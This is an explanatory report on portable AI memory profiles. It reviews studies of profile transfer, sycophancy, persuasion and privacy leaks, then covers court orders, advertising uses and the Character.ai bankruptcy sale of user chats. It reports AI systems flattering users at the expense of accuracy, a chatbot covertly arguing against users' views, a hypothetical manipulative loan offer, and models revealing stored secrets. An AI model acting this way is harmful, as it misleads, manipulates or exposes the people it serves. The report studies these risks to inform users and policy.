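Most of those questions had a right answer, but there is no right answer to how long a reply should be. Nam and colleagues therefore trained a small model to write summaries of users and judged each summary by how well a reward model could use it to predict the user's choices. Better predictions gave the summariser a higher reward. They trained the two models in alternation, so each adapted to the other.

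The experiment with real users drew on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries compared answers from about 20 language models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were given summaries of 308 people who had not appeared in training. Neither model had been trained to use the summaries. Answers written with the summary beat the model's default answers 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1.

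Another reward model, not the 308 people themselves, rated these answers, using the people's replies to a survey about what they wanted from an assistant. Nam and colleagues tested a reward model of this kind on real choices by PRISM participants, and it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The summaries clearly changed the answers in ways that raised their ratings, but it is much less certain that 72% of the people would have agreed.

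Chen and colleagues instead kept the model that writes the answers fixed while training their summariser. They then passed the summaries to eight other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o compared each answer with the same model's default answer and chose the one that better suited a written persona. A win rate of 50% means the summary made no difference, so the gain is the win rate minus 50 percentage points.

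| Task | Win rate in the original model | Average win rate in eight other models | Share of the gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for five levels of education | 63.8% | 70.8% | About 150% |
| Reviews that suit a person's taste in tone and length | 81.0% | 79.9% | About 96% |
| Conversation with detailed, varied personas | 55.4% | 52.6% | About half |

The original model had only three billion parameters, so a share above 100% probably means that stronger models make better use of the same summary. The last row is weak evidence, because the original gain of 5.4 points was barely larger than its margin of error. Although the average doesn't show it, Claude 4 Sonnet's answers on that task suited the personas less well with the summary than with no profile, winning only 37.6% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues suggest that eight examples of a persona's choices, spread over many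 topics, contained little useful information for a summary.

For these tasks, a summary worked better than the raw examples it was based on. Putting the examples into the prompt gave average win rates of 63.1%, 62.9% and 43.0%. Goyal and Ray found the opposite for facts, where both models did much better with the full transcript than with notes. The difference makes sense because any detail in a transcript might be the answer to a factual question, while a taste for simple explanations fits in one sentence and the other details in the examples are a distraction.

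A profile written as text may still not work in another model. In a further test, Chen and colleagues trained the summariser and the answering model in alternation, so that each adapted to the other. The summaries grew to around 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, about nine times their previous length. When the original, untuned answering model used these summaries, the win rate was 17%, compared with 52.5% for summaries trained the usual way. The summaries had become useful mainly to the model trained with them. Joint training does not always have this effect, since Nam and colleagues also used a form of it and their summaries still helped GPT-4o. But a company that tunes its memory feature closely to its own model could unintentionally make its exported profiles less useful to rivals.

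### Combining data from several services

A portable profile could also combine data that no single company holds. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this with 15 people in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026). The participants downloaded their records from Amazon, Google and Twitter/X, ran AI agents built on Claude Code over them, and reported only the resulting scores.

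In one task, the agent ranked everything the person bought in the following three months alongside 40 similar decoys. With only Amazon data, at least one real purchase appeared in the top five 86.6% of the time. Adding Google searches and YouTube history raised this to 90.0%. The improvement was statistically significant across 351 rankings, but these came from only 15 people, and each ranking used a year of data that overlapped heavily with the next ranking's.

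In the other task, the agent recommended YouTube videos, and participants, who did not know which data had produced each recommendation, said whether they would want to watch them. They accepted 53.3% of recommendations based on YouTube history alone and 61.6% when the agent also had the other records. About four fifths of the improvement came from videos about interests the person had not shown on YouTube, for which acceptance rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. Acceptance rose only from 61.5% to 64.6% for interests the person had already shown on YouTube.

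The experiment supports combining data, but it does not test whether a profile works in another model. Wang and colleagues call their results preliminary and list the amount of data as one factor that future experiments need to separate from its variety. More data of a single kind, such as an extra year of YouTube history, might also have helped.

How much a profile helps also depends on how relevant its memories are to the new task. *MemoryCD* (2026) tested how well models could predict people's preferences for home and kitchen products from memories of other kinds of shopping. With memories about electronics, GPT-5's average error fell from 0.43 to 0.30, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 0.9 to 0.55. Memories about the same people's books barely helped. Combining all three sources often improved results, so adding less useful memories did not necessarily make predictions worse. Still, what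 an assistant learned from Hanna's recipes may not help much with her contract reviews.

### Taste, style and values

Many of the users in these experiments are invented. Goyal and Ray scripted theirs, Xu and colleagues generated theirs, and Chen and colleagues used synthetic personas in their main tests. This lets researchers know the right answer, but a synthetic user has no motives beyond those in the script, whereas Hanna may have had a reason for refusing Rotterdam besides the one she gave her boss.

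The experiments also cover short periods of use. PRISM participants had at most six conversations each, and Chen and colleagues assume that preferences stay fairly stable. Xu and colleagues cover a year, but with synthetic data. Wang and colleagues used a year of real records at a time, but participants judged all their videos in a single session. Nobody in these experiments moved a profile to a new assistant and used it for several months, which is when an outdated or mistaken entry would start to cause problems.

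Star ratings, clicks and purchases are evidence of a person's taste, which is a poor substitute for their values. Someone may buy cheap furniture because they like it, because they care about saving for their children, or because it was the only kind in stock.

Nam and colleagues came closest to testing whether values transfer. They used PRISM, in which some conversations are about values and others about controversial subjects, and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to predict which of two answers a person had chosen, with and without the learned summary.

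| Conversations | GPT-4o, without and with summary | GPT-4.1, without and with summary |
|---|---|---|
| About values | 65.7% → 77.3% | 75.5% → 78.7% |
| Controversial | 52.2% → 73.0% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| People not in the training data | 65.9% → 72.1% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

The summaries greatly improved GPT-4o's predictions of real people's choices. For GPT-4.1, they produced about nine more correct predictions among 277 conversations on values, and none for people it had no earlier data about. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, could already infer most of the information in the summaries.

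The published summaries mostly describe how a person likes subjects to be discussed. One user preferred "detailed, balanced responses avoiding definitive statements when there's uncertainty". When asked whether Jesus is the Son of God, GPT-4o used this summary to add the views of Judaism and Islam to its answer. A devout Christian and an atheist could both want that. A preference for balance may well come from a value, such as tolerance, but the summary doesn't show what the person believes or what they would give up for those beliefs.

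*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes people's values in plain-language profiles and measures how well the profiles predict their ratings. The profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in examples of each person's ratings, and they were more informative than demographic details. The paper leaves tests on additional models for future work. It also leaves for later the study of profiles that contain conflicting values and of whether people feel well represented by their profiles.

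None of these experiments measures the transfer of values separately from style. To do that, researchers would need pairs of answers that have the same length and tone but recommend different things. One answer might advise Hanna to take the job in Rotterdam and the other to stay near her children's school. Researchers could then check whether the new model, given her old profile, predicts her choice as well as the old model did. They would also have to ask her why she made that choice. If Hanna turned Rotterdam down because she was about to resign, "puts family before career" would predict her decision correctly in both models even though family wasn't her reason.

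## Experiments on flattery, persuasion and disclosure

In most of those experiments, answers that suited the user better scored higher. But an answer can suit Hanna simply because it tells her what she wants to hear. If she asks whether she was fair to her boss over Rotterdam, an assistant that has stored "puts family before career" may say yes, even though she never told her boss she was planning to leave. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy.

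A detailed profile could make an assistant more sycophantic, help it change Hanna's mind, or lead it to mention something she wanted to keep private. Researchers have tested all three effects, usually with far less information about each person than a year of chats would provide.

### Flattery

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges take their everyday questions to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. A language model then wrote a memory profile from each student's conversation.

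The flattery experiment used ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had condemned all ten posters, so each question had an unwelcome answer. The researchers reworded the posts so that any of the students might have written them. Five models then gave short replies, with and without information about a student, and GPT-4o checked each reply for any suggestion that the user had done something wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it contained no such suggestion, however mild. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

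| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's full conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

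With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in about three-quarters of its replies. But a profile does not always increase flattery: GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, was no more flattering with one than without.

In three of the models, a short profile increased flattery more than the long conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its reply. They did not test the same prompt with a stranger's profile, which would have shown whether the prompt or the personal details mattered more. Part of the effect may have nothing to do with the user. When the researchers replaced the student's conversation with unrelated synthetic chats of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 points in Llama 4 Scout.

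If the personalization prompt is the main cause of flattery, transferring Hanna's profile could change how much an assistant flatters her even if every entry arrives intact, because the receiving company writes its own prompt.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found another cause of sycophancy in the step that extracts entries from conversations. It compared three memory systems across five models, using synthetic conversations and questions with correct answers. Models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats, and extraction accounted for a substantial part of the increase. One remedy it proposes is to store the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's. This probably helps because the assistant's replies may include corrections. If Hanna once wrote that a fixed-rate mortgage can never cost more than a variable one, and the assistant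 explained why it can, a system that stores only her words keeps her mistake without the correction. Copying and pasting a profile into a new assistant involves further rounds of extraction, but these experiments did not measure how those rounds affect sycophancy.

A stored mistake can also affect factual answers. In a preliminary test for *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a familiar but false memory before a neutral question. One example was a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most affected of three models, answered 56.1% of questions correctly without the memory and 40.2% with it, and its sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The main benchmark embeds such memories in long simulated dialogues. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on objective facts fell from 49.1% with no memory to 30.6% with the whole dialogue.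 Because the researchers wrote the memories to mislead, the figures measure how much harm a bad entry can do when it comes up, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

The benchmark also tests whether a model applies a true preference too widely. In one example, a user who likes concise writing asks for a team report with detailed requirements. The model should follow the requirements. Hanna's contract review would test the same thing.

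*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of memory that encourage sycophancy: strong beliefs, preferences tied to a person's identity, and claims of expertise. Correcting the profile would not prevent all sycophancy, because accurate entries can also encourage it. For example, an entry recording that Hanna has run deliveries for years could lead a model to accept her opinion about a delivery contract when it should check the terms.

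A more accurate profile may increase one form of sycophancy. In a second test, Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain possible US government policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics on a four-point scale. Access to the conversation did not significantly change the average rating. But explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the students' views when the model had inferred their politics very accurately than when it had not inferred them at all. Whether this is a fault depends on the request. Hanna might want a policy explained in terms she cares about, but she would be worse informed if the explanation left out the objections.

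The students used a single chatbot for only two weeks. The researchers built the profiles with a simple prompt because companies do not offer their memory features through the interfaces researchers use. A commercial profile built over a year could have a stronger effect, or the company could have trained its model to resist that effect.

### Persuasion

An assistant could also use Hanna's profile to choose arguments likely to persuade her. To talk her into the Rotterdam job, for example, it might begin with the schools there.

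Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

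When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such facts. Leaving aside ties, this means GPT-4 with personal facts was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time (1.812/2.812 = 64.4%). Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

However, the relevant comparison for a profile is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04). In September 2026, in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and revised the P value to 0.07. The best estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. In the same terms as before, GPT-4 with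 the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%). The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether personal details help a great deal or not at all.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a large randomised experiment and found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but that tailoring them to a reader's personal attributes gave no advantage over generic ones. Giving GPT-4 more attributes, or different ones, did not change the result. The researchers suggest that the best case for a policy may be the same for most people, or that GPT-4 may have had a poor grasp of what narrow demographic groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that this does not prove tailoring to be ineffective, since they had tried only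 one model and one way of prompting it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the wider findings on personalized persuasion as conflicting. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In large experiments that Hackenburg led in 2025, personalization had only small effects, and factual detail mattered more.

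Some of this conflict arises because the studies compared different things. The 81.2% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal facts to people without them, so it combines any benefit of the facts with any general advantage of GPT-4. The studies also used different kinds of information, and a psychological profile may be a better guide to which argument will work than someone's age and employment status. Message length may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and choosing the right argument could matter more in so little space than in a longer reply, which can include several.

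### Persuasion without a profile

An AI can be very persuasive while knowing little about its audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts who didn't know the people they were trying to persuade. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's views 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved views a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

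The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. This cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the human persuaders relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions, they did no better than when they relied on facts.

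Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the number of claims matters. One is that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear one that convinces them. If this is right, an AI that can make 37 claims has little need for a profile to predict which one would convince Hanna.

The relationship may not hold everywhere. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI tried to weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Telling the AI to be concise roughly halved the length of its replies and removed about a third of its claims, but did not detectably reduce its effect on people's belief. Telling it to argue without evidence sharply reduced that effect.

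Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI had also persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. But neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

An assistant that talks to someone every week could keep renewing its influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

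Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The most likely reason is that participants were exposed to less covert argument. People seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot while asking for recipes, so a chatbot that argues only when the subject comes up may have few chances to do so. The open conversation was entirely about that subject. It also came at the end, when some of the covert arguments were already weeks old.

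Openness itself is unlikely to explain the gap. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people such a warning before the chat reduced persuasion on UK policy issues. One version of the warning included the chatbot's exact instructions. The results conflict on whether a warning protects people, but neither suggests that it makes an argument more convincing.

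None of these experiments tested a profile built up over months. Salvi and colleagues used six survey answers, and Hackenburg and Margetts used a list of personal attributes. The eight-week experiment was long enough for a profile to develop, but it varied how the chatbot argued, not what it knew about participants. A long-lived profile might aid persuasion in ways that a short survey cannot. It could show that Hanna worries about mortgages late at night, which would help an assistant choose both an argument and when to make it. She may also trust an assistant she has used for a year more than a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

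Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign has access to the technology. That fits the eight-week result, although a 1-point shift would be hard to notice in an election.

### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

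The AI system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must also aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Suppose an assistant has learned that Hanna worries about money at night. At 11 p.m. it offers her an expensive loan and falsely tells her the offer ends at midnight. If she signs and ends up in serious debt, the ban could well apply. If the assistant offers the loan at the same hour but describes it honestly, the ban probably does not apply. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

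A second ban, also limited to cases of significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation. A learned profile can therefore contain weaknesses that are useful to a salesperson but fall outside this ban, such as an anxious temperament.

Most of the behaviour in the experiments would fall outside both bans. An assistant that wrongly tells Hanna she treated her boss well may flatter her without using any purposeful technique, and the harm will usually be small. A commercial chatbot that secretly argued about economic policy would be easier to call deceptive, but it would be hard to show that a 1-point change in opinion had caused anyone significant harm.

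The bans apply to what an AI system does to people. They do not cover storing a profile, sending it to another company, or accidentally revealing a secret in a reply.

### Disclosure

Hanna's plan to resign is useful for her assistant to know when it helps her plan her household budget for the spring. If the plan appeared in an email to her boss, she could lose a reference or her last few months of pay. Researchers often analyse such cases with *contextual integrity*, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for the people involved and the purpose, so sharing the same fact can breach confidence in one setting but not in another.

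CIMemories, a benchmark from 2025, applies this idea to assistants with memory. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains, it gives a model an invented person's stored details and asks it to perform tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. For each combination of detail and task, the benchmark has a label showing whether sharing is appropriate. Medical history, for example, does not belong in a loan application. Three of Hanna's entries might have these labels:

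| Entry | Ordering a team lunch | Asking her boss for a day off | Planning her own budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Needed | Inappropriate | Harmless |
| Plans to resign in March | Inappropriate | Inappropriate | Needed |
| Anxious about money | Inappropriate | Inappropriate | Harmless |

The benchmark needs both kinds of label because a model could avoid every leak by never using the profile. Such a model would not disclose the resignation, but it would also ignore Hanna's food preferences and order her a beef sandwich.

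*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that frontier models had violation rates of up to 69% on CIMemories. A violation is a stored detail that a model revealed where it did not belong. The 69% figure is the worst result among the models tested, on tasks that the researchers designed to invite mistakes, so it is not an estimate of how often Hanna's assistant would leak her plan in an email.

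Even a low rate of disclosure can matter over time. If an assistant has a 1% chance of mentioning the resignation in any one email to a colleague, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one slip in 40 emails is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Hanna can catch many slips by reading each draft before she sends it, but she has less protection if the assistant sends routine messages by itself.

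The format of the memory may also matter. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* observes that earlier attempts to reduce over-personalization gave the model a flat list of facts and left it to select the ones relevant to the task. The paper tests alternatives, such as grouping facts by area of life. People also paste a flat list when they move between assistants today, so any grouping in the old system would be lost unless the new assistant rebuilt it.

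*Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it worse at judging what to keep private. One such model volunteered details of an inheritance dispute in connection with a visa application. A company could therefore make an assistant less discreet by updating the model, without changing the user's profile.

Some leaks would be difficult for a benchmark to detect. Suppose Hanna asks for a delivery rota for April and May, and the assistant leaves her off it. The reply never mentions resigning, but her boss can work it out. A model could also infer a secret that is not in the profile from other entries. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for hidden risks of this kind across separate sessions. Hanna's plan carries the same kind of risk, because deleting the line about March did not remove the other clues to it.

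### The same profile in more hands

An assistant with a memory can flatter its users, persuade them and leak their information even if they never switch assistants. Distinguishing between moving a profile and copying it helps identify what portability adds to these risks.

If Hanna moves her profile and the old company deletes its copy, one company still holds it, but her risk could rise or fall depending on the new assistant. In the experiment with students' profiles, switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT 5.1 would probably have reduced the flattery a person received, and switching the other way would have increased it.

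If she keeps both assistants, two companies hold the profile, but the chance of a careless disclosure may be no higher. Suppose she divides her 40 emails equally between two assistants that each have a 1% chance of a slip per email. The probability of at least one slip is still about 33%, because she sends the same number of emails. If the second assistant has a 5% chance of a slip per email, the probability rises to about 71%. A second copy therefore increases the risk of this kind of leak mainly when the second assistant is more likely to slip. The risk of theft rises with every copy, because each gives an attacker another target.

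A transfer can also remove the information that an assistant needs to be discreet. Hanna's original entry recorded that nobody at work knew about her plan, but the list her old assistant wrote for Claude said only "Goal: leave current job in March". If she had left that line in, Claude would not have known the plan was secret, and even a model that respected confidences perfectly could have mentioned it to a colleague. A format with a field for who may know each fact would prevent this loss.

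Portability may also make a second opinion less useful. At present, Hanna can take a question to an assistant that has no information about her and compare the answers. If both assistants have stored "puts family before career", they may both approve of her decision about Rotterdam for the same bad reason, and their agreement would look like confirmation. She could avoid this by asking in a temporary chat without memory, provided she realised the profile was affecting the answer.

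For persuasion, the main change is who can use the profile. If the old company earns its money from subscriptions and the new one from advertising, the entry about money could become commercially useful as soon as it is transferred. The experiments give little reason to think that a few personal facts make an AI much more persuasive, but they did not test a year-old profile used by a company with something to sell.

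If Hanna's employer runs the second assistant, the employer may be able to read what the assistant stores, so her boss might learn about March even if the model never reveals it in a reply.

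## Who has gained access to stored profiles: courts, advertisers, buyers and attackers

Other outsiders besides Hanna's employer might want to read her profile. Since 2025, judges have ordered OpenAI to keep and hand over users' chats, and advertisers have begun to target people based on what they tell an assistant. An investor has bid for the chat histories of a bankrupt chatbot service, and ordinary businesses have tried to insert mentions of themselves into assistants' memories.

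Cases like these prove that such access happens, but not how often, because a case usually becomes public only when somebody sues, a company fails or a security team investigates. Most of these cases involve chats rather than finished profiles, but Dash and colleagues showed that whoever holds the chats can extract a profile from them.

### Courts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered the company to keep every output log it would otherwise delete, including logs that users had asked it to delete. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

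OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the lawsuit. A chat that a user deleted that June would have disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy.

Wang's next order, in November 2025, required OpenAI to give the publishers' side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought that removing identifiers and limiting who could see the sample protected users' privacy well enough.

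The first of these protects some chats better than others. Without Hanna's name, her email about Rotterdam still describes a mother of two who runs deliveries for a furniture company and has just refused a promotion. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says many people don't realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify them.

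Two rulings on 10 February 2026 dealt with people who had used an assistant to prepare for their own court cases. In one, Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan let prosecutors use documents that Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had created with Claude while working through his defence. FBI agents had seized the documents in a search of his home. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's talks with a lawyer secret, did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities. American law separately protects documents prepared for a lawsuit, but that protection did not apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to write them.

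In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti reached the opposite result for Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment case against Gilbarco. The company wanted records of her use of AI tools. Patti treated those records as her preparation for the case and did not accept that typing something into ChatGPT amounts to showing it to an opponent.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer and Heppner was not. Neither decision makes ordinary chats confidential. If Hanna sued her employer over an unpaid bonus, its lawyers could ask for her chat about resigning in March, which she wrote to plan her budget, not to prepare a case.

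In Heppner's case, the agents found the documents in his possession and did not need to ask Anthropic for them. If Hanna exports a list of memories and leaves it on her laptop, a search or a court request can reach that list too.

### Advertisers

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its services. Somebody who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership for this purpose. The launch excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their advertising preferences, but they could keep their AI chats out of the system altogether only by not using Meta AI.

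That list of topics does not include money, so Hanna's questions about mortgage rates could be used to target ads. Those questions are worth more to a lender than an interest in hiking is to a shoe shop.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. It matched ads to the subject of the conversation, past chats and how the user had responded to earlier ads. Users could turn this personalization off. OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It said advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never a user's chats or memories.

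That promise limits who can read a profile, but not who can benefit from it. ChatGPT's memory draws on the same past chats, so a fact in the profile can affect which ad Hanna sees even though no advertiser can read it. If she clicks on an ad for debt advice, the company selling it can still guess why she came.

People inside the companies have access too. King, Klyman and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. In 2025, Google warned Gemini users that human reviewers read some conversations, and that it could keep the reviewed ones for up to three years even if the user deleted them. Such policies change often, and a company may do less than its policy allows.

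### The sale of Character.ai

A company that promises never to sell its users' data may later go bankrupt with that data as one of its few remaining assets. Character.ai is a service on which people talk to invented characters, some of whom play therapists or doctors. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company behind it, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced a plan to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, meaning that a buyer would not take on the seller's old debts and disputes.

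The assets in the planned auction of Character.AI users' chats include the histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). In some of the chats, users talk about suicide, hurting themselves or an eating disorder. The records tie every conversation to an account and an internet address, along with any risk score the company gave a user it had flagged.

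A risk score is inferred data, so a user could rarely export it. If the whole company is sold, the buyer gets the score along with everything else.

#### What the company had promised

The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, objected in late October. Smalley reports that its filing quoted the chatbot's answer to users who asked whether their conversations would be shared: "Not without your explicit permission." The written privacy policy allowed Character.ai to transfer personal information if the company was sold. The Trustee called the policy ambiguous and pointed out that Character.ai had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer.

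*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains why the wording of a privacy policy matters under American bankruptcy law. A court first looks at the policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. If that policy does not forbid transferring personal information to outsiders, this part of the law adds no restriction. If the policy does forbid it, the sale must either comply with the policy or go through a review, in which an independent *consumer privacy ombudsman* advises the court on what users stand to lose and how to reduce the harm. The ombudsman can start as little as seven days before the hearing.

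So the strength of the protection depends largely on a policy that the seller wrote and could revise. Character.ai argued that its policy permitted the transfer and that no ombudsman was necessary. A version from August 2025 already allowed it to disclose "certain information" in a sale of its assets, so the suspicion that it added the permission in July looks weak. But the attorneys general found another sentence in the policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," which a user could reasonably have read as a promise that covered this sale.

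At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. A month later, North Carolina's attorney general announced that the court had ordered that one be appointed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

#### The buyer and its terms

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the first company to bid for the app and its chats, was formed on 13 November, and Character.ai chose it as the opening bidder a day later. Character.ai wanted to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge accepted the bid only on condition that the company name them. It named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

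The contract of 16 November, described in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), is the most detailed evidence of what a buyer may ask for. It required a court order that approved the transfer of chats and account data without further consent, freed the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations, and imposed no duties that the buyer had not accepted. Character.ai made promises about user consent and age checks, but these were to expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitment in the contract about privacy after that.

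Saubestre told Smalley in October that a new owner would be bound by the old privacy policy unless users agreed to a change. The contract, which came two weeks later, was written so that the buyer would not be bound by that policy. On 23 November, forty-two attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could sell the data again without telling anyone. They asked the court to reject the terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

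Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a much higher bid. Disney separately bought a licence to some of the technology.

| | Opening bid for the app | Winning bid for the app | Disney's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash | $20 million |
| Adults' chats | Included | Included | Excluded |
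| Chats from accounts of under-18s | Included, according to the attorneys general | Excluded, according to Character.ai | Excluded |

Excluding minors was a real concession, but probably an incomplete one. Character.ai stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Many of the children's chats must therefore be at least a year old, and some of those children are now adults. When it announced the result, the company promised to leave out the accounts of under-18 users. It did not explain how it would treat chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 15, or the accounts of children who had given a false age.

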